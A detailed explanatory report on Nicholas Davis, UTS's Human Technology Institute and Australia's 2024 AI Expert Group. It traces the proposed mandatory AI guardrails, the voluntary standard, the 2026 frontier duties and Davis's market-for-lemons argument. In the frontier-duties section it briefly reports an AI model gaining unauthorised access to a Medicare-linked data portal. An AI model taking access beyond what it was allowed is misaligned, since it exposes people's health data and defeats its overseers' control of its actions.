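# Nicholas Davis, the Human Technology Institute and Australia's 2024 AI Expert Group

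## Who sat on the AI Expert Group, and whether Davis was a member

The AI Expert Group was a temporary panel of twelve specialists who advised the Australian Government in 2024 on mandatory rules for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose intended use or general capability could cause serious harm. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, announced the appointments on 14 February 2024. The members included Edward Santow but not Nicholas Davis. Because both men are co-directors of the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), it is easy to mistake Davis for a member.

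HTI works on how organisations develop and use new technology and how governments regulate it. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an HTI submission to the government, describes the institute as having expertise in data science, law and governance, policy and human rights, and as advising federal, state and territory governments on AI reform. Santow, a human rights lawyer, co-founded it. According to *Professor Nicholas Davis*, a biography on the Responsible Investment Association Australasia's website, before joining HTI Davis was Head of Society and Innovation at the World Economic Forum in Geneva, sat on its executive committee, and later became managing partner of SWIFT Partners, a Geneva consultancy. He wrote *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* with Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder. He is Industry Professor of Emerging Technology at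 UTS.

### Where the group came from and what it had to do

In mid-2023 the government ran a public consultation called Safe and Responsible AI in Australia. It drew 510 submissions, 447 of them public, and the government published an interim response in January 2024. A Senate committee later summarised that response in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. The government held that many uses of AI carry no risk that calls for regulation, and that low-risk uses should continue largely unimpeded. It concluded that existing laws did too little to prevent harm from high-risk uses, and that the speed and scale of AI could make some harms irreversible. It therefore undertook to consider mandatory obligations for those who develop or use high-risk systems.

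*Online Safety Act Review* (2024), which officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that June as a submission to a separate inquiry, gives a fuller version of the reasoning. Consumer law and many other Australian laws mainly offer redress after something has gone wrong. People who don't know that an AI system is involved may never learn that it has harmed them, and so never seek redress. Preventive duties would not depend on the injured person noticing the harm.

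The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said the interim response included a temporary expert group as an early action. According to the terms of reference quoted in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (Copyright Agency, 2024), the group was to advise the department on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails" for the safe design, development and deployment of AI in high-risk settings. "Guardrail" is the government's word for a duty on organisations that build or use AI, such as testing a system or keeping records.

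By June, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the group had three matters to consider. The first was how to define high risk. A workable definition had to leave low-risk applications alone, fit with definitions abroad, and cover general-purpose AI, whose dangers do not come from any single application. The second was what the guardrails should contain. Officials had collected examples from overseas: impact assessments, testing before deployment, human oversight in proportion to the risk, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and giving them a way to challenge its results. The third was how to legislate, with options ranging from amending existing laws to passing a single Australian AI Act. InDaily's *Govt panel to consider restrictions on high-risk AI technology* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, also listed the labelling of AI-generated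 material, including watermarks on images, and openness about the data behind AI models.

The group was purely advisory. It gave officials its views before ministers considered the options and before public consultation on them opened in September 2024 with the department's proposals paper.

The group's twelve members first met on Friday 2 February 2024, nearly two weeks before the group was publicly announced on 14 February. Nickels (2024), in *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group*, a research centre's notice of that date, reported the group as "announced today". Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, said the group would run until 30 June and that the government was considering longer-term arrangements. The government planned a permanent AI Advisory Body, funded it in the 2024–25 budget and then abandoned it. Information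 Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* reports that the department cut 275 applicants to a shortlist of twelve, then told them the body would not proceed. That shortlist is separate from the membership of the AI Expert Group. Hawke (2025), in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI*, an opposition press release, also treats the two bodies as separate.

### The twelve appointees

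Husic published a short description of each appointee. The grouping by field below is approximate because several appointees work across law, ethics and computing.

| Appointee | Main field | Post or expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Angus Lang SC | Law | Barrister; intellectual property and AI |
| Jeannie Paterson | Law and ethics | Founding co-director, Centre for AI and Digital Ethics |
| Edward Santow | Law | Human rights lawyer; co-founder of HTI |
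| Nicolas Suzor | Law | Queensland University of Technology (QUT); governance of digital technologies |
| Kimberlee Weatherall | Law | Chief investigator, ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society |
| Terri Janke | Indigenous cultural and intellectual property | International authority on the subject |
| Simon Lucey | Computer science | Director, Australian Institute for Machine Learning, University of Adelaide |
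| Toby Walsh | Computer science | Leading roles at UNSW and the research body Data61 |
| Peta Wyeth | Computer science | Human-computer interaction and human-centred AI |
| Bill Simpson Young | Computer science and ethics | Chief executive, Gradient Institute, which works on responsible AI |
| Bronwyn Fox | Science | Chief Scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency |
| Aurélie Jacquet | Standards | Chair of Australia's national AI standards committee |

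Eight of the twelve members were professors, and several had other affiliations in common. Suzor and Weatherall were chief investigators at the same research centre. *Govt appoints AI expert group*, published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reports that Walsh, Jacquet and Weatherall also sat on the AI ethics committee of the society, the professional body for people in computing.

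Going by Husic's descriptions, nobody on the list came from a trade union, a consumer organisation, a business association, a large technology company or a regulator. The department described the appointees as "spanning industry, academia, and legal expertise", but industry is hard to find among them. Simpson Young ran an institute whose purpose is ethical AI, and Jacquet advised on certification. Neither was there to represent the firms that would have to comply. In the same June submission, officials identified people with cognitive disability, displaced workers and older people as likely to suffer more of the harm, but no appointee's listed post has a connection to any of those groups. An expert can understand the position of people she does not represent, and the government may have wanted technical and legal advice first and interest groups later. Its plan for the permanent body explicitly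 included civil society and industry.

"Good reform is never just the domain of technical experts," Santow said on his appointment, in the notice that UTS (2024) published on 15 February. He urged the government to work hard to give civil society, business and the wider community a chance to contribute.

The federal opposition welcomed the group but called it a "missed opportunity", according to Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024). Paul Fletcher, the shadow minister for the digital economy, called the members "esteemed individuals" but asked how anyone could expect serious policy advice from a body that was to cease on 30 June. He accused the government of setting aside a complex issue as too hard. David Coleman, the shadow communications minister, said the country needed "outcomes, not process". Fletcher also wanted more attention to Australia's competitive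 position, and iTnews' *New AI group established* (2024) quotes him as saying that the country produced fewer than 200 PhDs in AI a year.

Fletcher's objection to the short term was partly fair. Five months is long enough for a group to comment on a draft set of duties, which the department published that September, but too short to see the public's response and revise its advice. The permanent body that might have done so never met.

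### The evidence on Davis

Husic's list is the strongest evidence because he appointed the group, said it had twelve members and named all twelve. Davis is not among them, though the list includes Professor Nicolas Suzor of QUT, who has a similar first name. iTnews and Information Age reprinted the same names that week, but both were working from Husic's announcement, so their lists add little.

A day after Husic's statement, UTS announced Santow's appointment and nobody else's. If Davis had also been appointed, the university would hardly have left him out, since he and Santow were co-directors of the same institute.

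In HTI's submission of 4 October 2024, eight months after the group began work, Farthing and colleagues identify Santow as the member. The February documents list only the first appointees, so they cannot rule out that one co-director later handed the seat to the other. Santow, unlike Davis, was one of the submission's four authors, and he was the person best placed to know.

Davis's published biographies are the weakest evidence on this question. The Responsible Investment Association Australasia's biography lists a seat on the Consultative Panel of ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, fellowships at Oxford's Saïd Business School, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Australian National University, and a place on the board of a European innovation academy. *Professor Nicholas Davis*, a speaker's biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists the same posts. Neither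 mentions the AI Expert Group. The omission proves little on its own, because people often drop short appointments from their biographies once they lapse, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

On 5 September 2024 the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, welcomed the government's proposals and described itself as "an active participant" in the temporary group, which is hard to reconcile with a closed list of twelve members. The press release (AIIA, 2024) does not explain in what capacity it took part, and Husic did not list any appointee as its representative. If the group had observers, proxies or members who joined later, his list would not include everyone who took part. The passages of the terms of reference that the Copyright Agency quoted cover the group's purpose and the plan for a permanent successor, and neither provides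 for such people. In June, four months after the first meeting, the department still counted twelve appointees, which suggests that no one had been added by then.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded the association among the industry bodies at roundtables in March 2024 on the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, separate non-binding guidance released on the same day as the proposals paper. A more ordinary explanation, then, is that the association may have treated the two processes as one in its press release, or may have met the expert group as an outside party and counted that as participation. Neither would make it an appointed member. Davis may also have discussed the group's work with Santow or with officials, but neither his biographies nor the documents from UTS and HTI include such a claim.

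The group may have continued past its planned end on 30 June. In the October submission, three months after that date, Farthing and colleagues wrote that Santow "is a member", in the present tense. An extension would explain this, and officials might well have wanted to keep the twelve members on because the permanent body was running late. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ministerial Submissions from DISR Science and Technology Group* (2024), a log released under freedom of information law, lists the papers that one of the department's divisions sent to the minister in June 2024. An entry for 3 June concerns the selection process for the permanent body, and another, dated 25 June, concerns the same process "with amended timeframe".

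No visible title in the log refers to an extension. This is only limited evidence that there wasn't one, because the department blacked out two titles completely, and the exemptions marked on the page include those for Cabinet documents and internal deliberation. An extension might also have gone to the minister in another month, or needed no formal submission. The Senate committee, reporting in November 2024, wrote only that the group "was to operate until 30 June 2024". Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reports that the group had wound up by December 2025, but doesn't give the date it ended. HTI may have reused a sentence from an earlier document. An unannounced extension would explain the wording equally well, and would mean only that Santow served longer than the minister had first planned.

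## What the group contributed to the September 2024 proposals, and what became of them

On 5 September 2024 the department published *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* and gave the public four weeks to respond. Officials proposed ten guardrails, a way to decide which AI is high-risk, and three ways to write the guardrails into law.

### Deciding what is high-risk

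The department divided high-risk AI into two categories. One covers systems whose uses people know or can foresee. An organisation would assess its own system by considering the risk of harm to:

- an individual's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- an individual's legal position or reputation, or anything "similarly significant"
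- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- the Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law.

A sixth principle concerns how severe and extensive those harms would be, including how many people they would affect, how likely they are and how well any safeguards work. Organisations would weigh all six together. Officials set no score or threshold at which a system becomes high-risk.

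The European Union's AI Act and Canada's draft law list high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Australian officials leaned towards defining high risk by principles instead, because a list can cover harmless software in a sensitive field and may not keep up with new technology. They asked the public which approach it preferred.

One of the department's examples is a service that scans CVs and decides whether applicants are suitable for a job. The human rights principle applies because such a service could discriminate by sex, race, age or disability. Amazon scrapped a recruitment program that favoured men. Losing a chance of work may also be a "similarly significant" effect, and officials mention online recruitment without human intervention as a possible case. If the errors fall mostly on one community, the principle on groups applies as well. Health and safety has little relevance here, but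 scale matters because a flaw in one product can affect applicants to every employer that buys it. The department classed the CV scanner as high-risk, though software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

The other category is general-purpose AI, which consists of models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as the model behind ChatGPT. Nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model, so the department proposed to define the category by what a model can do. Officials were inconsistent about which models to include, limiting the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models in one passage and proposing to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models in another. They also asked whether to identify high-risk models by a technical threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 on a measure of computing, or on the advice of a scientific panel. The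 answer would have determined whether the law applied only to a few large companies or also to many small developers.

### The ten guardrails

| Guardrail | What organisations would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible for compliance and how they manage it |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, and keep looking for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality, legality and origin of data, and protect the system |
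| 4. Testing | Test before release and monitor afterwards |
| 5. Human oversight | Make sure qualified people can understand the system and intervene |
| 6. Notice | Tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content |
| 7. Challenge | Give people a way to complain about or contest a result |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Share information about data, limitations and failures with other organisations involved |
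| 9. Records | Keep technical records and give them to authorities on request |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before release, and repeat the assessment periodically |

Makers of general-purpose models would have to attack them in tests to find dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to tell the government about the training.

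The department divided the work between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use or supply it to provide a product or service. Under the testing guardrail, a software company that built the CV scanner would measure the scanner's performance before selling it. A sensible test for a recruitment tool would compare error rates for men and women. An employer using the scanner would then monitor it.

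An employer can't monitor the scanner well without knowing its weaknesses. The supply-chain guardrail would therefore require the company to describe the scanner's limitations and the data behind it, and the employer to report failures back to the company. The notice guardrail would require the employer to tell applicants that AI was making decisions about them, and the challenge guardrail would require it to run a complaints process.

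The department gave the developer no duty under that last guardrail. Officials also wanted developers to take account of trade secrets when sharing information, so an employer could be left answering complaints about scores it cannot explain. The employer might itself become a developer if it retrained the scanner on records of its past hires. Officials had not decided how much adaptation would make an employer a developer, and asked for views.

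### Three legal routes

The department described a domain-specific approach, in which agencies would add the guardrails to the laws they already administer. Businesses know those laws, and each regulator knows its own sector. But many existing laws cover organisations that use AI and not those that develop it. Agencies could impose pre-sale duties only where the existing law allows them, as it does for medical devices. They might also move at different speeds or adopt different definitions.

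Framework legislation would give the whole economy one definition of high-risk AI and one set of guardrails. These would take effect only when Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would enforce them with their existing penalties. The definitions would be consistent, but the gaps in the regulators' powers would remain.

An AI Act would bind developers and deployers directly. An independent regulator would enforce it, either a new body or an existing one with more powers. Sector laws could take precedence where they already gave equal protection. The department acknowledged that an Act could duplicate other laws and that a regulator would take time and money to set up. Its analysis favoured an Act for its coverage of developers and its consistent enforcement, but the department did not choose an option.

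### How much came from the group

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in its announcement that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the AI Expert Group. The ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making where several of the group's members worked, made the stronger claim in its article *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group "led the development" of the proposal.

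The centre was in a good position to know what its members had done, but it also had a reason to play up their role. Its article is also inconsistent, because the opening paragraph describes a paper that the department developed with the group's assistance. That description matches the department's account and the group's advisory remit. "Led" may be loose wording, or it may reflect how much work the members did, but the article doesn't include details that would settle which.

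In the proposals paper, officials attribute one view to the group by name, which is that AI differs from other software in ways that call for a specific regulatory response. Public submissions made a similar point, and officials cite an international scientific report in support. Elsewhere, they credit the group's advice alongside earlier consultations, continuing discussions with industry, academia and civil society, and work across government.

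Foreign law probably shaped the guardrails more visibly than any adviser did. Officials wrote that they drew on the EU's AI Act and Canada's draft law, and they matched most of the ten guardrails to provisions in one or both. The accountability guardrail follows Canadian requirements, the list of records follows the EU's, and the definition of general-purpose AI is adapted from a Canadian one. The group did not invent these models, but it may have helped officials choose among them or fit them to Australian law.

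The group is more likely to have influenced the distinctively Australian parts of the proposals. The data guardrail includes Indigenous Data Sovereignty, which concerns Indigenous peoples' control of data about them, and Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, which is Terri Janke's field. Officials also mentioned First Nations values when describing the group's expertise. Her influence is therefore plausible, though other people consulted could have raised the same concerns.

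Neither the announcement nor the proposals paper reproduces the group's advice or minutes. Without such a record, nobody can attribute a particular guardrail, principle or legal option to the group, let alone to one member.

### HTI's response

HTI's October 2024 submission, which Santow co-wrote, shows what one member's institute thought of the result and is evidence of his public position on legislation.

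Farthing and colleagues argue that the main response to AI should be technology-neutral law, meaning law that applies whatever technology an organisation uses, with AI-specific legislation in a secondary role. They express no view on the government's balance between the two, and assume that it intends to proceed with something like the guardrails. On that basis they accept either framework legislation or an AI Act. If there were an Act, they would prefer one closer to Canada's draft than to the EU's, because Canada's is simpler.

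They did consider the matter urgent. Their example is Meta, which let European users refuse to have their personal data train its AI models but did not offer Australians the same choice, because no Australian law required it. They argue that reforming existing laws one by one would leave gaps and inconsistencies while the harms spread.

Their largest proposed change is to base the definition of high risk on the human rights that Australian legislation already lists, because "risk of harm" has no settled legal meaning. An organisation would then use a risk matrix to weigh the setting, the likelihood and severity of harm, any safeguards and the possible public benefits. Two of their examples show why the setting alone is a poor guide. Software that manages a hospital's stationery is low-risk although it is used in healthcare, while a supermarket system that secretly matches shoppers' faces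 to their social media profiles is likely to be high-risk.

Counting benefits in the definition of high risk could let a developer argue that its product's usefulness takes it out of the high-risk class, even though products that are both useful and dangerous most need testing and oversight. Farthing and colleagues propose that an independent authority be able to review an organisation's assessment of its own system. This would help mainly if the review were compulsory in serious cases, and they leave open whether it should be.

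They suggested two more guardrails. One would require a plan for safely retiring an AI system, including what happens to its data and to the people who depend on it. The other would require organisations, in specified settings, to consult the people a system affects. They were undecided on whether the law should also require a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The department had proposed following countries that treat military and national security uses of AI separately. HTI opposed any broad exemption and proposed that security bodies apply to an independent authority for specific exceptions, much as police apply for a warrant. Farthing and colleagues point out that Australia's work safety law already permits limited exceptions for the defence force without excusing it from the whole Act.

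Under their proposal on liability, the law would presume that whoever makes a decision using AI is liable for unjustified harm that results. A rejected job applicant, for example, would not have to work out whether the employer or the software company was at fault. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the software company was responsible. HTI had reservations about letting people sue over a breached guardrail alone, since a breach might have harmed nobody. It preferred to let someone with an existing claim use the breach to support that claim.

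Farthing and colleagues also question how well the conformity assessments would work. They cite evidence that companies sidestepped a 2021 New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring algorithms, or failed to publish poor results. They argue that self-assessment should not be enough for certification, and propose that outside auditors check most high-risk systems and a regulator check the most dangerous.

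These requests show that the department's text did not simply record what HTI or Santow wanted, but not that he had argued for the same changes inside the group and lost. He may have raised them and met resistance from officials or other members, or HTI may have developed some of them only after reading the paper. HTI's approval of other parts, such as the guardrails on supply-chain transparency and records, is not evidence that Santow wrote them. HTI had not reached a view on general-purpose AI and referred the government to specialists such as the Gradient Institute, whose chief executive was also in the group.

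### From the guardrails to the frontier duties

The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (30 November 2025) reported that the government had decided against a separate AI Act and would rely on existing laws. The National AI Plan came out on 2 December 2025, according to New Kerala's *Australian govt releases national AI plan*. The plan's priorities included retraining workers and attracting investment in data centres. A new AI Safety Institute was to evaluate emerging AI capabilities from 2026.

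That decision ended the whole-of-economy Act. In principle, ministers could still have added guardrails to existing laws one at a time, and one duty similar to the notice guardrail is being introduced that way. Neely (2026) explains in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The rule applies where a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone, even if a person reviews the output.

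Ministers returned to broader AI regulation in July 2026. Matulionyte (2026) reports in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and new national standards. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that the standards would build on the government's existing expectations for data centres. Those expectations included paying for new power supply and grid connections. Computer Weekly reported that the government expected to legislate them in early 2027. A consultation paper in September extended the plans to safety conditions for training frontier AI, the most advanced models.

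A security breach added pressure. OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The same day, Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them.

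White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the duties as a response to the breach. The breach was probably the main reason for the timing, but the September consultation on frontier training suggests some of the policy was already under way. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also describes wider international unease after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

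Companies would have six duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security during development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. White also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety and security framework.

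| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Frontier duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI in any sector, and developers of general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models that operate or seek to operate in Australia |
| What triggers a duty | The harm a use could cause, or a model's general capability | A company's position at the frontier; an incident triggers a report |
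| Who checks | The developer, a third party or a public authority | Independent evaluators |
| Who enforces | Undecided: existing regulators, or one independent regulator under an AI Act | A dedicated regulator, with significant penalties |

The 2026 plan is firmer about enforcement than the 2024 proposals and covers far fewer organisations. Both address testing powerful models and disclosing information about them to the government, but many governments have considered similar measures, so the overlap doesn't show that the AI Expert Group influenced the new duties.

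EconoTimes reported that, as of 10 November, the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. Two weeks later Neely wrote that the government intended to legislate the national standards, including conditions on frontier training, in early 2027. The duties will not be binding until Parliament passes them. The penalties are also unsettled. The government accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches, whereas HTI had argued in 2024 that criminal liability would be excessive except where a company seriously defied a regulator or court.

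The frontier duties would not cover the employer with the CV scanner, or the software company unless it also developed one of the most advanced models. A frontier model inside the scanner might be independently evaluated, but none of the reported duties specifically requires testing for discrimination in hiring. Discrimination law still applies once discrimination has occurred. The new privacy rule may give a rejected applicant a line in the employer's privacy policy, much less than the notice and complaints process the department proposed in 2024.

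## What Davis worked on and what he argued in public

The mandatory guardrails never became law, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which contains ten guardrails for organisations, came out on the same day as the proposals paper. HTI helped create the standard. Davis welcomed it that day in an HTI statement and argued for it in The Conversation, a website where academics write for a general audience.

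### HTI's part in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The government's National AI Centre produced the standard and thanked its partners HTI, the Gradient Institute and CSIRO's Data61 for their extensive contributions. KPMG, a consulting and accounting firm, and Gilbert+Tobin, a law firm, supported HTI's work, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024). InnovationAus' *CSIRO teams with UTS on AI safety standard* reports at least a dozen roundtables with CSIRO and the Responsible AI Network, which included business, professional and consumer bodies. HTI said it focused mainly on giving the guardrails a human-centred basis that puts people's safety and rights first.

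Davis's own role is harder to establish. The National AI Centre's acknowledgements list organisations and public offices, and name only one individual, a reviewer called Kendra Vant. They include HTI but not Davis, which does not establish whether he took part in the work or wrote any of it.

In June 2023, Davis and Sophie Farthing presented HTI's report on how Australian companies govern AI, when about two-thirds of businesses said they were using AI or planning to (Human Technology Institute, 2023). In the Human Technology Institute's *The State of AI Governance in Australia Webinar*, Davis said the project had begun the previous September. On 21 May 2024, he led a public panel with the heads or commissioners of Australia's corporate, competition, privacy and online safety regulators, according to the Human Technology Institute's *ASIC x UTS*. The AI Expert Group was still at work then,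 but HTI ran the panel separately, with ASIC.

Each of the standard's three partners also had a link to the AI Expert Group, through Santow at HTI, Bill Simpson Young at the Gradient Institute and Toby Walsh at Data61. The first nine voluntary guardrails closely match the first nine mandatory ones. Those links may have helped keep the two sets consistent, though the department published both and could have aligned them itself.

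### How a deployer would use it

The standard covered developers too, but the department wrote mainly for deployers because businesses had told officials that deployers needed guidance most. A deployer would start by making a senior person accountable for its use of AI. It would then set up processes for the whole organisation and apply them to each system. For each one, it would write down who might suffer harm, set a measurable test for each harm, and run the tests before switching the system on. In one of the department's examples, a factory uses cameras to detect hazards. The factory requires that the system catch more than 90% of hazards and that fewer than 30% of the stoppages it triggers be unnecessary.

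Most deployers buy their AI from someone else, so nine of the ten guardrails came with purchasing advice. The buyer should ask about the supplier's data, known risks and test results, agree who will monitor the system, and write the answers into the contract.

In another of the department's fictional examples, a supplier offers a chain of 15 shops facial recognition software to identify shoplifters. The software is 99% accurate, which could mean three wrong identifications a day among 300 visitors. Staff ask whether it is equally accurate for everyone and learn that accuracy falls to 95% for particular racial groups, which would mean 15 errors per 300 visitors. The supplier can't explain where its data came from or how well the data represent the population, and the chain decides not to buy. The example illustrates what a good buyer might do, but it isn't evidence of what real buyers did.

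The two sets of guardrails differ at the tenth. The voluntary one concerns stakeholder engagement. An employer using the CV scanner would consult the people it affects, including groups that the software might treat unfairly, and look for unwanted bias. The mandatory one concerned conformity assessment. Before the scanner's release, someone would have to show that it complied with the other guardrails. Consultation can reveal harms that an assessor would miss, but it doesn't prove to an outside buyer that a product works. The department advised organisations to prepare for future assessments by improving their record keeping, transparency and testing.

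### What replaced it

The standard was the government's main guidance for little more than a year. On 21 October 2025, the National AI Centre published *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended the advice to developers. The six practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control.

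The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said it made the change because businesses wanted simpler advice. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University had predicted in Scimex's *Government proposes mandatory rules for high risk AI*, a September 2024 collection of expert reactions, that the first guardrail's references to accountability processes and regulatory compliance would put off small businesses.

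The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since marked the standard as no longer in use and named the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices* as its replacement. That guidance has one version for organisations planning or trialling AI and another for those already using it.

### Davis's argument about the AI market

In *How Australia's new AI 'guardrails' can clean up the messy market*, published on 5 September 2024, Davis argued for AI rules from the buyer's point of view, whereas most defences of such rules start from harm to the public. He called the market a mess because people don't know how AI systems work, when they are using them, or whether the results help or hurt.

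Davis gave the example of a company that had asked his advice on a generative AI service costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The company feared falling behind its competitors and could not choose between suppliers. Within 15 minutes it emerged that the company had no reliable information about what the service would do for the business and did not know how its staff were already using generative AI.

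The buyer in the story didn't know how its own staff used AI because it had failed to find out, not because the supplier was hiding it. Davis accepted that decision-makers' lack of skill and experience was part of the problem, but he also pointed to information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows much more about the product than the other. He argued that AI makes this worse because models are complex and often hidden inside other products, and because organisations increasingly use them for important choices. In the short term, companies selling AI gain by withholding information from naive customers.

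Davis then drew on the well-known economic result that poor products can take over a market, or make it fail, when buyers cannot judge quality. George Akerlof set out the theory in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars as the main example, and later shared a Nobel prize for work on the subject. Buyers who cannot tell whether a car is sound will not pay a sound car's price, so owners of sound cars keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer less.

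The same reasoning works with AI systems. The figures here are invented for illustration and come from neither Davis nor Akerlof.

| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to supply | $80,000 | $10,000 |

Half the systems on offer are good. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value:

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $60,000

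That is less than the $80,000 a good system costs to supply, so good suppliers leave. Buyers realise that only bad systems remain and offer at most $20,000, which still covers a bad supplier's costs. As a result, only bad systems sell, even though each sale of a good one would have created $20,000 of value for the buyer and supplier to share.

Now suppose a check that costs $5,000 can prove that a system is good. A good supplier's total cost rises from $80,000 to $85,000, but a buyer will pay up to $100,000 for a system that has passed, so good suppliers return to the market. The check is worth paying for as long as it costs less than $20,000.

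The market does not always need intervention. If at least three-quarters of the systems were good, the average value would be at least $80,000 and good suppliers could stay in the market without any check. Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as ways sellers reassure buyers, and a business can often try a subscription service before committing much money to it.

The case for relying on disclosure is also weaker for AI than for the cars in Akerlof's model. A car's owner in that model knows whether it is sound, but a software company may not know how well its CV scanner will work on one employer's applicants, because that depends on who applies and how recruiters use the scores. Even if an honest supplier discloses everything it knows, the buyer may still not know how well the system will work. The buyer then needs to test it in its own setting, as the standard also recommended.

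### Whether voluntary standards would fix it

Davis expected businesses that adopted the standard to understand their own systems better, ask their suppliers better questions and demand answers. As more businesses adopted it, he thought, suppliers in Australia and abroad would feel pressure to offer products fit for purpose, and it would become cheaper for everyone to judge a system's quality. He thought buyers could start immediately and should not wait for the government.

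The standard's obvious weakness is that a company could adopt the easy guardrails and ignore the rest. The department said that full adoption meant all ten, but nobody checked. Alex Jenkins of Curtin University told Scimex that voluntary guidelines left significant gaps in accountability, citing CV filtering as an example. In the numerical example, a bad supplier could easily copy a good supplier's unverified statement that it follows the standard, so the statement would not distinguish good systems from bad.

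Pressure from customers also depends on their bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to sign until a supplier explains its test results, but a firm with 50 employees may have to accept the supplier's usual contract. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University thought the guardrail on sharing information would be hard to put into practice because companies protect their data and methods. The standard allowed developers to protect commercially sensitive information.

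Even a formal check can be too lax. Shaanan Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, warned that such general guardrails would encourage companies to hire an auditor to tick off requirements on a spreadsheet. If every supplier in the example takes the $5,000 check and all good systems pass, the average value of a passing system falls below $85,000 once more than about 23% of bad systems also pass. Good suppliers then leave again, and buyers are back where they started, with the cost of the check added.

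More basically, the buyer is often not the person at risk. Davis wrote that wider adoption would help people judge the systems they buy, rely on or are "being judged by". Market pressure works for the systems people buy, since they can go elsewhere, but a job applicant does not choose the CV scanner and cannot switch to another. The employer may be content with software that saves money and unfairly rejects some good candidates.

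Davis wanted the government to go beyond voluntary adoption by speeding up law reform, clarifying existing rules, and improving transparency and accountability. He supported the proposed mandatory guardrails, arguing that current law had limited ability to prevent many AI harms, and he expected the government's principles to cover any system with a legal effect. These measures matter more than voluntary adoption to people who cannot choose the systems used to assess them.

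### Regulation, trust and Robodebt

Davis listed low public trust among the signs that something was wrong. *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation's submission on the mandatory proposals, disputes the idea that rules would fix this. The Center, part of a US think tank, argues that more regulation past a baseline does not necessarily raise trust or use, because trust grows with experience of a technology. Its support for this is a 2018 paper by its parent organisation on privacy rules and internet use, which is weak evidence for a claim about AI.

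Survey evidence from the University of Queensland suggests otherwise. Steve Lockey told Scimex that 77% of Australians surveyed would be more willing to trust AI if organisations monitored its accuracy and reliability, and 61% if organisations held an AI ethics certification. Belief that safeguards were adequate predicted trust better than perceived benefits, perceived risks or knowledge of AI. But people were reporting what they thought would reassure them, and a survey association does not show that passing a law would change their behaviour.

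Davis's market argument doesn't depend on that result. In the example, the check helps because it lets buyers tell good systems from bad ones. If buyers trusted systems more but couldn't tell them apart, they would only pay more for bad ones.

The Center for Data Innovation makes a stronger objection, that a duty to test means little until someone decides what to test for. That differs by sector, with bias mattering most in criminal justice and reliability in power networks. The Center wanted the government to set those aims for each sector before imposing duties. The standard left organisations to set their own criteria, which suits a manufacturer that knows its machinery but lets a careless company choose tests it will pass.

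Davis also warned of "thousands of Robodebt-esque crises" in business and government. Robodebt, an automated government scheme introduced in 2016, matched income data to decide whether welfare recipients owed money. It sent more than 700,000 debt notices, 470,000 of them wrong. The Center for Data Innovation cites Robodebt as a reason not to have AI-specific rules, arguing that the main failures were poor policy and supervision. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, also at Queensland, told Scimex he agreed that Robodebt was not technically AI, but he thought the guardrails addressed what had gone wrong, including the lack of any process for people to challenge the results.

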